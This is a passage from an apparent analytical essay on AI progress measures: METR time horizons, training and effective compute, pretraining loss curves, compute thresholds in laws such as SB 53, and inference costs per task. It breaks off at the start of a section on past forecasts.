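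*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information, according to which recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If the current horizon is 40 hours, it would reach a working month after two doublings, in mid-2027.

The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is not clearly an acceleration. It falls between TH1.1's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

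Press reports made the comparison harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) states that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original result was seven months, and four is close to the figure for recent models on TH1.1. Readers who compare 3.6 months with four will see almost no change, while those who compare it with the seven months in the 2025 paper will think the pace has nearly doubled.

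Joining TH1.1 to TH2 is difficult because the TH1.1 tasks can't measure the best models. Only models with horizons below about 16 hours can be used to link the two, so the newest part of the trend line depends on TH2 alone. The previous revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If a change of tasks raised horizons by 55% more at the end of a year than at the start, it would add 0.63 doublings to that year's growth. Without that addition, a doubling time of 3.6 months would be 4.4 months.

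Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and maths by having a computer check millions of answers, but a computer can't easily check whether a research idea is good.

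Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results. METR has to choose whether to add these judgment tasks to its main series. Adding them may slow the measured pace because the tasks have changed, while keeping them separate would mean the headline figure describes only work that computers can check.

### From benchmark hours to working hours

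METR has never presented the time horizon as a measure of all work. It explains on its page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, because most jobs involve other people, knowledge of earlier decisions and results that software can't score. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure part of this difference by rating the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success by about 8 percentage points. However, success rose over time about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. If that pattern extended to real work, the chart would overstate ability there but show the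 right growth rate.

Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that it may not extend that far. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on research tasks at OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Those gaps equal a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the latest rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated line.

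The METR-style figures in that comparison were extrapolated from ECI scores, not measured, so they contain the errors of both series. Four months is also a short period for judging a slope. But a growing gap would be more serious than a constant one, because a fixed correction could not make the chart a reliable guide to real work.

Results from other fields depend on whether the time a task takes people predicts how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite one study in which human time hardly predicted difficulty on video-understanding tasks, and another in which it was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found the method useful for ranking models on a set of maths and programming puzzles, but it treats the resulting horizons as summaries specific to that benchmark, which depend on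 the people timed and the mix of problems.

As horizons get longer, it becomes less clear what the hours mean. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them at the same time. Cotra argues that most month-long software projects are partly like this. People divide them into pieces, and a year-long project consists largely of shorter projects.

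If long projects could be divided perfectly into shorter tasks, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records could make progress on a project of any length. The difference between a month and a year on the chart would then mean very little. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months.

A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time that a large team would need. That may better measure work that can't be divided among people, but a project that takes one person a year might take a team only a few weeks. If a chart switched to team time without retiming its older tasks, the change of unit would look like a slowdown in AI progress.

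## 2018 to 2026: Training compute, effective compute and prediction loss

Benchmark scores and time horizons describe what finished models can do. Other trend lines track how much arithmetic goes into training, how efficient that arithmetic is, and how well the resulting model predicts text. Forecasters like these lines because a company can plan next year's computing budget but not next year's benchmark scores. But the meaning of "training compute" has changed a good deal since 2018.

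### How to count a training run

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it does one multiplication and one addition per parameter (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), so reading costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. This gives

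training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Developers rarely publish those two numbers any more, so analysts often work from the hardware instead:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. If 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 16-bit operations per second, run for 90 days at 40% utilization, they perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An analyst who took the peak speed from Nvidia's chart would get four times as much, because the chart's figure is for 8-bit operations and includes operations skipped because they involve zeros.

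The first formula can also mislead, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, entering the full trillion overstates its compute 20-fold.

### OpenAI's line of 2018

Amodei and Hernandez published the best-known early chart of training compute in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018). They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, which OpenAI later revised to 3.4 months. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold between the image classifier AlexNet and the Go program AlphaGo Zero. They compared this with the 12-fold increase that Moore's law would have produced with an 18-month doubling time. OpenAI later changed the comparison to a two-year doubling time and a sevenfold increase.

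The difference between 12-fold and 7-fold is trivial next to 300,000-fold. The bigger problem is that Moore's law describes a single chip, while the chart shows the total computation done by all of a developer's chips during a training run. If better chips account for a factor of 12, the remaining factor of 25,000 must have come mostly from using more chips for longer and from chips better suited to the task. Doubling every 18 months accounts for only 3.6 of the 18.2 doublings. Much of the growth therefore came from spending, which cannot grow 11-fold a year for long.

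The chart also combined different kinds of training. AlexNet learned from a fixed collection of labelled photographs, while most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into playing against itself to create the games it learned from. The chart counted each addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of precision, which OpenAI admitted made "FLOP" a slight misnomer. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) covered many more models and found much slower growth from 2010 to 2024 than OpenAI's chart showed.

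### What counts as training now

Nearly all of GPT-3's compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Generating an attempt takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes another 6. Chips also tend to run well below their peak speed while a model generates text, so converting chip-hours into FLOP at the pretraining rate overstates the compute used.

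Developers also train models on text written by other models, known as synthetic data. It isn't obvious which model's training compute should include the compute used to generate this text. The invented figures below show how much the answer can matter.

| Work behind one model | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
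| Synthetic data written by a larger model | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Experiments to choose the method | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The total triples between the first row and the last. A trend line that counts only pretraining in its early points but everything in its late points would overstate growth by that factor. Counting only pretraining throughout keeps the measure consistent, but leaves out a growing share of what makes the model good.

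None of the rows includes the compute a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models do better when they can write more before answering, so one training run can produce several levels of ability. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute at answering time and written reasoning all arrived within a few months in 2024. Their effects are therefore hard to separate in any chart of ability against training compute.

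### One model, two values of effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer get the same performance from fewer operations. Analysts express this as effective compute, the compute that a fixed reference algorithm would need to match a model's performance:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

The formula is simple if the multiplier is the same for small and large models, but the multiplier often changes with scale. Suppose a company invents a training method and tests it in small runs of 10^20 FLOP. The old method needs three times as much compute to do as well, so the multiplier is 3. At 10^25 FLOP, the old method would need 30 times as much. If the company then trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP using the multiplier from the small runs and 3 × 10^26 FLOP using the one for large runs.

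The second value fits the definition better, because it is the compute the reference algorithm would need to match this particular model. But to measure it directly, the company would have to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP on an obsolete method. In practice, the company fits a curve to small runs of the old method and extends it, so the value itself depends on extrapolation.

A multiplier that increases with scale will rise as training runs get larger, even if nobody invents anything. If it rises smoothly from 3 to 30 as compute grows by a factor of 100,000, each tenfold increase in compute raises it 1.6-fold. A company whose training runs grow fivefold a year would then record 38% "algorithmic progress" every year from a single old invention. Anyone who expects algorithms to keep improving at their past rate after physical compute levels off is counting some of the effect of past compute growth as algorithmic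 progress.

The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. In the same example, the new method could match an old-method model of 10^25 FLOP with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a 17-fold reduction in compute. But the old method would need 30 times as much compute to match the new method's own 10^25 FLOP model.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) works out what this means for forecasts of whether AI systems that improve AI software could set off runaway progress without extra hardware. In many models, progress runs away if r is above 1, where r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs.

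In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the efficiency gain is about 3.3-fold. But in a runaway with fixed hardware, the company would still have only 10^25 FLOP for training. With that much compute, the new algorithms match what the old ones do with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. As a growth rate, this is about a quarter lower, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

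Davidson nevertheless expects the correction to be small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. Compute grows little between such measurements, so it can inflate each gain only slightly. A gain calculated once across several years of growth would be much further off. He asks companies to publish the data that would show whether his guess is right.

### Estimates from 1.5-fold to sixfold a year

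Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 results for language models released between 2012 and 2023. Each result measured how well a model predicted one of a few standard texts, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. They fitted a formula in which parameters and training data become more effective each year. They found that the compute needed for a given level of prediction halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain in compute efficiency per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

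In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) investigated where such gains came from. By their estimate, the earlier work implied a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they trained small models with individual inventions removed, they could account for less than 10-fold. Other inventions described in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10, so the known improvements explained a gain of less than 100-fold for small models.

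Most of the missing gain depended on scale. In 2012, the leading language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read a text one token at a time. The transformer, introduced in 2017, processes many tokens in parallel, and its advantage over the LSTM widened as the researchers increased the compute. Extrapolating that advantage to the size of frontier models brought the explained total to 6,930-fold. Nobody has trained an LSTM at that size, so the largest part of this figure comes from comparing real models with hypothetical ones.

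*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, instead estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach the same ability score fell. It fell about sixfold each year.

| Estimate | What later models have to match | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Prediction of text | at most 1.5-fold | at most 8-fold |
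| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | Prediction of text, extrapolated | 2.2-fold | 56-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction of standard texts | 2.8-fold | 180-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Ability score | about 6-fold | about 7,800-fold |

In the bottom two rows, the sixfold figure includes improvements that the 2.8-fold figure leaves out, because practice on maths problems can raise a model's ability score a great deal without making it any better at predicting Wikipedia. The two rows therefore do not show that the pace doubled between 2024 and 2025. The first row applies to small models, so it does not contradict the others, and it is the one to use for a laboratory that will never train a large model.

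The estimate based on ability is also weak because it divides by physical compute, which outsiders mostly have to guess. If analysts assume a model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train when it took 5 × 10^25, they underestimate its efficiency by a factor of four. If they leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, they overestimate its efficiency.

### OpenAI publishes its prediction record

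In November 2026 OpenAI published a series that needs neither benchmarks nor estimates of compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that nearly everything AI models can do comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that developers should share a measure of how well it predicts.

The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gave 50%, 80% and 20% to three successive tokens, its loss on them is (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.61) / 3 = 0.84. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

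OpenAI tested 13 models on code from its private codebase, which it keeps out of their training. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report that also gives the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
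| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (2024) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 (2025) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model (November 2026) | 0.732 | |

A loss of 0.99 means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR's range for the acceleration is four to ten times.

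### What a fixed text keeps constant

Scoring every model on the same text removes the main source of drift in benchmark indexes, because nobody has to splice an old test to a new one. Loss also has no pass mark that all good models reach, but part of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, the line would reach zero within five years, and a model would then predict every token of unseen code with certainty.

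Even when the text stays the same, the units can change, because loss is an average per token and developers sometimes change how they split text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage of 1,000 tokens is 900, or 0.90 per token. If a new scheme splits the passage into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well scores 900 / 950 = 0.95 and looks worse. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) passes on a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a switch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A shift of this size would have hidden a fall of about 0.05 before the break. Adding that fall back would lower METR's ratio from seven to between four and five.

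The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

Using a fixed test text also doesn't hold the models' training data constant. A developer who trains on more code will get a lower loss on code, even if the model predicts everything else no better, and Raschka mentions that companies are still tuning the share of code in their training data. If the test code is recent, newer models also benefit from having seen newer programming libraries.

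The choice of text may matter less than this. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares the loss of open-weight reasoning models with their ECI scores, and finds much the same relationship whether loss is measured on code, web pages or miscellaneous training data. Ivanov did not study OpenAI's models, but his results make it less likely that loss on code is misleading about loss in general.

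### Acceleration or catching up

METR's first, slower line averages one fast year and almost three flat ones. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released at most about a year apart. It then hardly changed until GPT-5.2 in late 2025, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss fell at least half as fast in the early period as in 2026, so the recent fall looks more like the end of a pause than something new.

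gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the pause from public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI could then apply all the accumulated improvements and use computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

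The two readings lead to very different forecasts. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and the internal model is at 0.732. Loss would reach that range in two to four months on the line fitted since February, or in 8 to 13 months at the average rate since GPT-4, about 0.048 a year. If the recent drop is a catch-up, it would lower the loss permanently but would not justify extending the steep slope.

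*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in reply, gives Anthropic's losses, which offer a partial check. Anthropic tests on different text, so only the changes in pace are comparable. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. From April to November it fell to 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2, or 0.022 a year, which is hardly any faster. But an unreleased Anthropic model had reached 0.225 by November, and ending the line there instead gives 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier pace.

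This comparison uses only the endpoints and covers only seven months. Still, neither version comes close to a sevenfold acceleration, which suggests that much of OpenAI's break is specific to OpenAI. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

### Where loss and ability part ways

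o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI, although their losses are nearly the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which takes place after the stage that loss measures. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than either model, yet scores 12 points below o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 133, then 140.5. Written reasoning doesn't lower the measured loss either, so the loss trend line also omits the gain from it.

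Trend lines for capability and loss bend in different years. Most of the capability measures that Epoch AI examined sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen steeply, without a comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). One possible reason is that, if a model's score depends on both pretraining and later training, faster gains from pretraining may have been offset by gains from reinforcement learning that began to slow at the same time.

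Another hypothesis, from METR, is that differences in how well models turn extra written tokens into better answers could explain why the loss broke its trend while the capability indexes did not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR published the idea on 5 December in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports.

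Ivanov measured how quickly the relation between loss and ability drifts. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rise over time 52% as fast as they do at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35 to 75%). About half of the progress therefore doesn't show up in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models, especially if a limit on loss pushed their developers to look for gains elsewhere.

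### Rules that use a compute threshold

Laws that regulate the most powerful AI models mostly identify them by training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years and that public estimates of Claude's training compute were typically too high.

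机器之心 reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. His point is about how much one can infer about a model from the compute of a single run.

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the models it was written for. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26 FLOP model from September 2025 with about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25, the figure the European Union already uses. That tenfold cut makes up for 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate,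 or 27 months at the 2.8-fold rate.

Lawmakers could index the threshold to algorithmic progress, but they would then have to choose among the estimates of that progress and specify a reference algorithm and a scale. In the earlier example, the model trained with 10^25 FLOP falls below a threshold of 10^26 if its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 and above it if its effective compute is 3 × 10^26. SB 53 settles one ambiguity in physical compute by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run.

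A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but can measure loss only once pretraining is under way and ability only after that. For a rule meant to trigger precautions in advance, a low compute threshold that catches many harmless models may therefore be better than an accurate measure that comes too late.

Pachocki proposes limits based partly on loss, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would automatically account for efficiency gains in pretraining. But a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan expects developers to respond by pairing smaller base models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

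Loss would be easy to manipulate as well. A developer can make it look worse by changing the final phase of training, or by testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this costs the developer almost nothing. A developer that wanted to look worse on an ability index would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results, and Kaplan thinks auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

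## 2023 to 2026: Spending per task and the price of a fixed ability

A developer pays for a training run once, but using the model costs money on every task. Capability charts usually leave out the cost per task. METR's time-horizon chart, for instance, is meant to show what models can do with so many tokens that more would hardly help. The line can therefore rise because models do more per dollar, because evaluators spend more per task, or both.

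### More work per dollar, or more dollars

In the invented example below, models do twice as much work per dollar every year, measured in human working time, while the evaluator quadruples spending per task.

| Year | Spending per task | Work per dollar | Longest task on the chart | Longest task for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| 1 | $4 | 20 min | 80 min | 20 min |
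| 2 | $16 | 40 min | 11 hours | 40 min |
| 3 | $64 | 80 min | 85 hours | 80 min |

The charted value rises eightfold a year, doubling every four months. At a fixed $1 per task, it doubles only once a year. If the evaluator stops raising the budget after year 3, the chart will also slow to one doubling a year.

But a fixed budget can be too strict a test when tasks get longer. Suppose people charge $60 an hour, and the model does a task worth $10 of their time for $1 in year 0 and one worth $5,120 for $64 in year 3. Spending per task grows 64-fold but falls from 10% of the human cost to 1.25%.

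### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) examines how costs have changed for AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Ord takes a task as long as a model's 50% time horizon and divides the cost of running the model on it by the number of hours the task takes a human. If this hourly cost stays level, AI keeps the same price advantage over people as tasks get longer. Ord couldn't use METR's total spending for this calculation because METR runs some models far past the point where their performance levels off.

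Ord instead used a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots each model's time horizon against the amount spent, on logarithmic axes. Points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and the line that just touches a model's curve gives that model's lowest hourly cost. Ord also marked where each curve's slope falls to 0.1, so that spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

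| | Hourly cost at a shorter horizon | Hourly cost near the longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45 minutes) | $120 (2 hours) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5 hours) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |

For GPT-5, these rates imply that a 45-minute task costs about $10 and a two-hour task $240, which is about 24 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long.

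Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable growth in spending explains part of METR's trend. If so, practical uses of AI would fall further behind that trend over time.

The evidence is limited, as Ord partly acknowledges. The chart covers few models, and the OpenAI costs seem to be estimates based on an older model, o1. He also compared models by horizon instead of release date. His OpenAI figures show hourly costs falling when the models are arranged by release date. GPT-5 came out four months after o3, reached a longer horizon and cost about a third as much per hour near its limit.

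The method can also overstate hourly costs. A time horizon comes from a fit to tasks of many lengths, so the budget for a model with a two-hour horizon may have to cover four-hour tasks that the model solves. If those cost $40 each, or $10 an hour, dividing $40 by two hours gives $20 an hour. However, the model fails half the tasks at its horizon, so a success costs more than an attempt. If failures were random and easy to spot, it would cost twice as much. In practice, models tend to fail the same tasks every time, so many retries would also fail.

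### Cost relative to human labour

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons the cost of running a model may rise. The model may be doing larger tasks, which would also take a person more hours, or its compute may cost more relative to a person doing the same task. Only the second brings AI closer to costing more than human labour.

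According to the article, most progress in 2025 probably did not depend on the second cause, though some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably did. Its charts use invented data, so they illustrate how Ord could be wrong but are not evidence that he is. A direct check would be to measure whether the cost per task doubles faster than the time horizon.

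According to *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026), agents can do most tasks either more cheaply than people or not at all. If so, cost seldom decides whether to use AI, because there are few tasks that agents can do but not more cheaply than people.

METR (2026) proposed a measure based on this pattern, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

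METR spent more than $10,000 running six agents on the problem and estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. Even the agent at the top of that range keeps up with people only until training is a little over 1% faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains were timing noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements.

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a chart of token costs alone would have left out most of the spending. METR thinks a better setup would cut costs considerably but would not change the expenditure horizons much.

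### What a fixed ability costs

Ord's figures cover only models that were among the best at release. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that once a model reaches a given ability, the cost of reaching it falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated this decline from prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by their price. They then measured how fast the cost of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

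| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

A factor below 1 means that costs rose, so the data for SWE-bench Verified don't establish that costs fell. The choice of score matters more than the choice of benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a score in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching one in the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. At those rates, costs would fall about 960-fold and 3-fold over two years.

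Some of the decline comes from cheaper chips and stronger competition. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can offer, and adjusted for hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

Models with the same benchmark score can also differ in ability. Developers often train cheap models to imitate the output of larger ones. Epoch AI cautions that such models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest, so the price of real work may be falling more slowly than the price of a fixed score.

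### Why the price per token misleads

Epoch AI had earlier measured the price per token of models that reached given scores on six benchmarks, and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The steepest decline, for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on only four models, whose prices fell 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The figure of about 900-fold comes from extending a fitted line to a full year.

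Even an accurate price per token can mislead, because reasoning models write far more tokens per answer than earlier models did. If the price per token halves while the model writes five times as many tokens per answer, an answer costs 2.5 times as much.

Later models may also need fewer tokens for the same result. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score in December. Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell about threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much. A chart of token prices would show a rise, although the same result had become cheaper.

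Changes in the mix of models can also distort the price trend. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. But prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, which amounts to only 44-fold and 15-fold falls over six years. Much of the 600-fold fall may therefore come from comparing expensive early models with cheap later ones.

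### Progress at a fixed budget

The cost of a given score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues find that running the best model of the day on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year.

They also estimated how much of the rise in scores accompanied higher spending. Among the models that offered the best score for their cost, the odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond grew 3.7-fold a year, but only twofold with cost held constant. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

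The GPQA result also depends on which models the analysis includes. Among the seven models that set new records, controlling for cost didn't change the trend. Seven is too few to separate the effects of cost and time when both rise together, so the slower pace is better established for the wider market than for the frontier.

A fixed budget can also hide real progress. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times as large as usual. Newer models generally did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A chart based on tests with a low token limit would miss some of that improvement, and more of it as models advanced.

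Even the ranking of models can change with the token budget. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found this with four fairly small models and limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens.

Plotting the cost of reaching a fixed score avoids having to choose a budget. However, METR (2026) notes in a review of such measures that a cost exists only for models that can reach the score. The plot therefore can't show how much better a new model is at something earlier models couldn't do at any price.

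### The comparison with chip power

Charts of clock speed before 2005 left out chips' power use, which rose until cooling became a limit. Spending on AI could become a limit in the same way. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

Spending that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew only 4.6-fold in a year. At those rates, a use that took up 0.1% of capacity would need all of it about a year later, so spending cannot keep growing at that pace for long.

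Still, spending has a less strict limit than power. A chip that uses too much power overheats whatever the buyer would pay, but a buyer can reasonably pay more for AI than for a person if the work is urgent or nobody else can do it. Total budgets are also still growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure will be almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

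The comparison is weakest on price. Once voltage stopped falling at its old pace, the energy needed to switch a transistor halved only every 38 months. If the cost of a given AI ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it halves every four to five months. A buyer who can afford only a tenth of the initial price would wait 12 to 17 months. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, because very small models probably can't have strong general abilities however developers train them.

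High initial prices therefore delay the use of AI, but they flatten the trend only if the delay keeps growing. Suppose the initial price of new abilities triples every year relative to what buyers will pay, and each ability's price then falls ninefold a year. Each year of progress at the frontier adds half a year to the wait, so affordable ability advances at two-thirds of the frontier's pace. Abilities that take six years to appear at the frontier take nine years to become affordable. If initial prices stay at a constant multiple of what buyers will pay, the delay doesn't grow, and the trends for frontier and affordable ability have the same slope.

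## 1999 to 2026: Forecasts that extended these lines

Forecasters have extended most of these lines to predict when AI would match people at some kind of work. The predicted date can be wrong because the line rose faster or slower than expected. It can also be wrong because the line never tracked performance at that work, or stopped tracking it. One error can make the date too early while the other makes it too late.

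### Kurzweil's 2029

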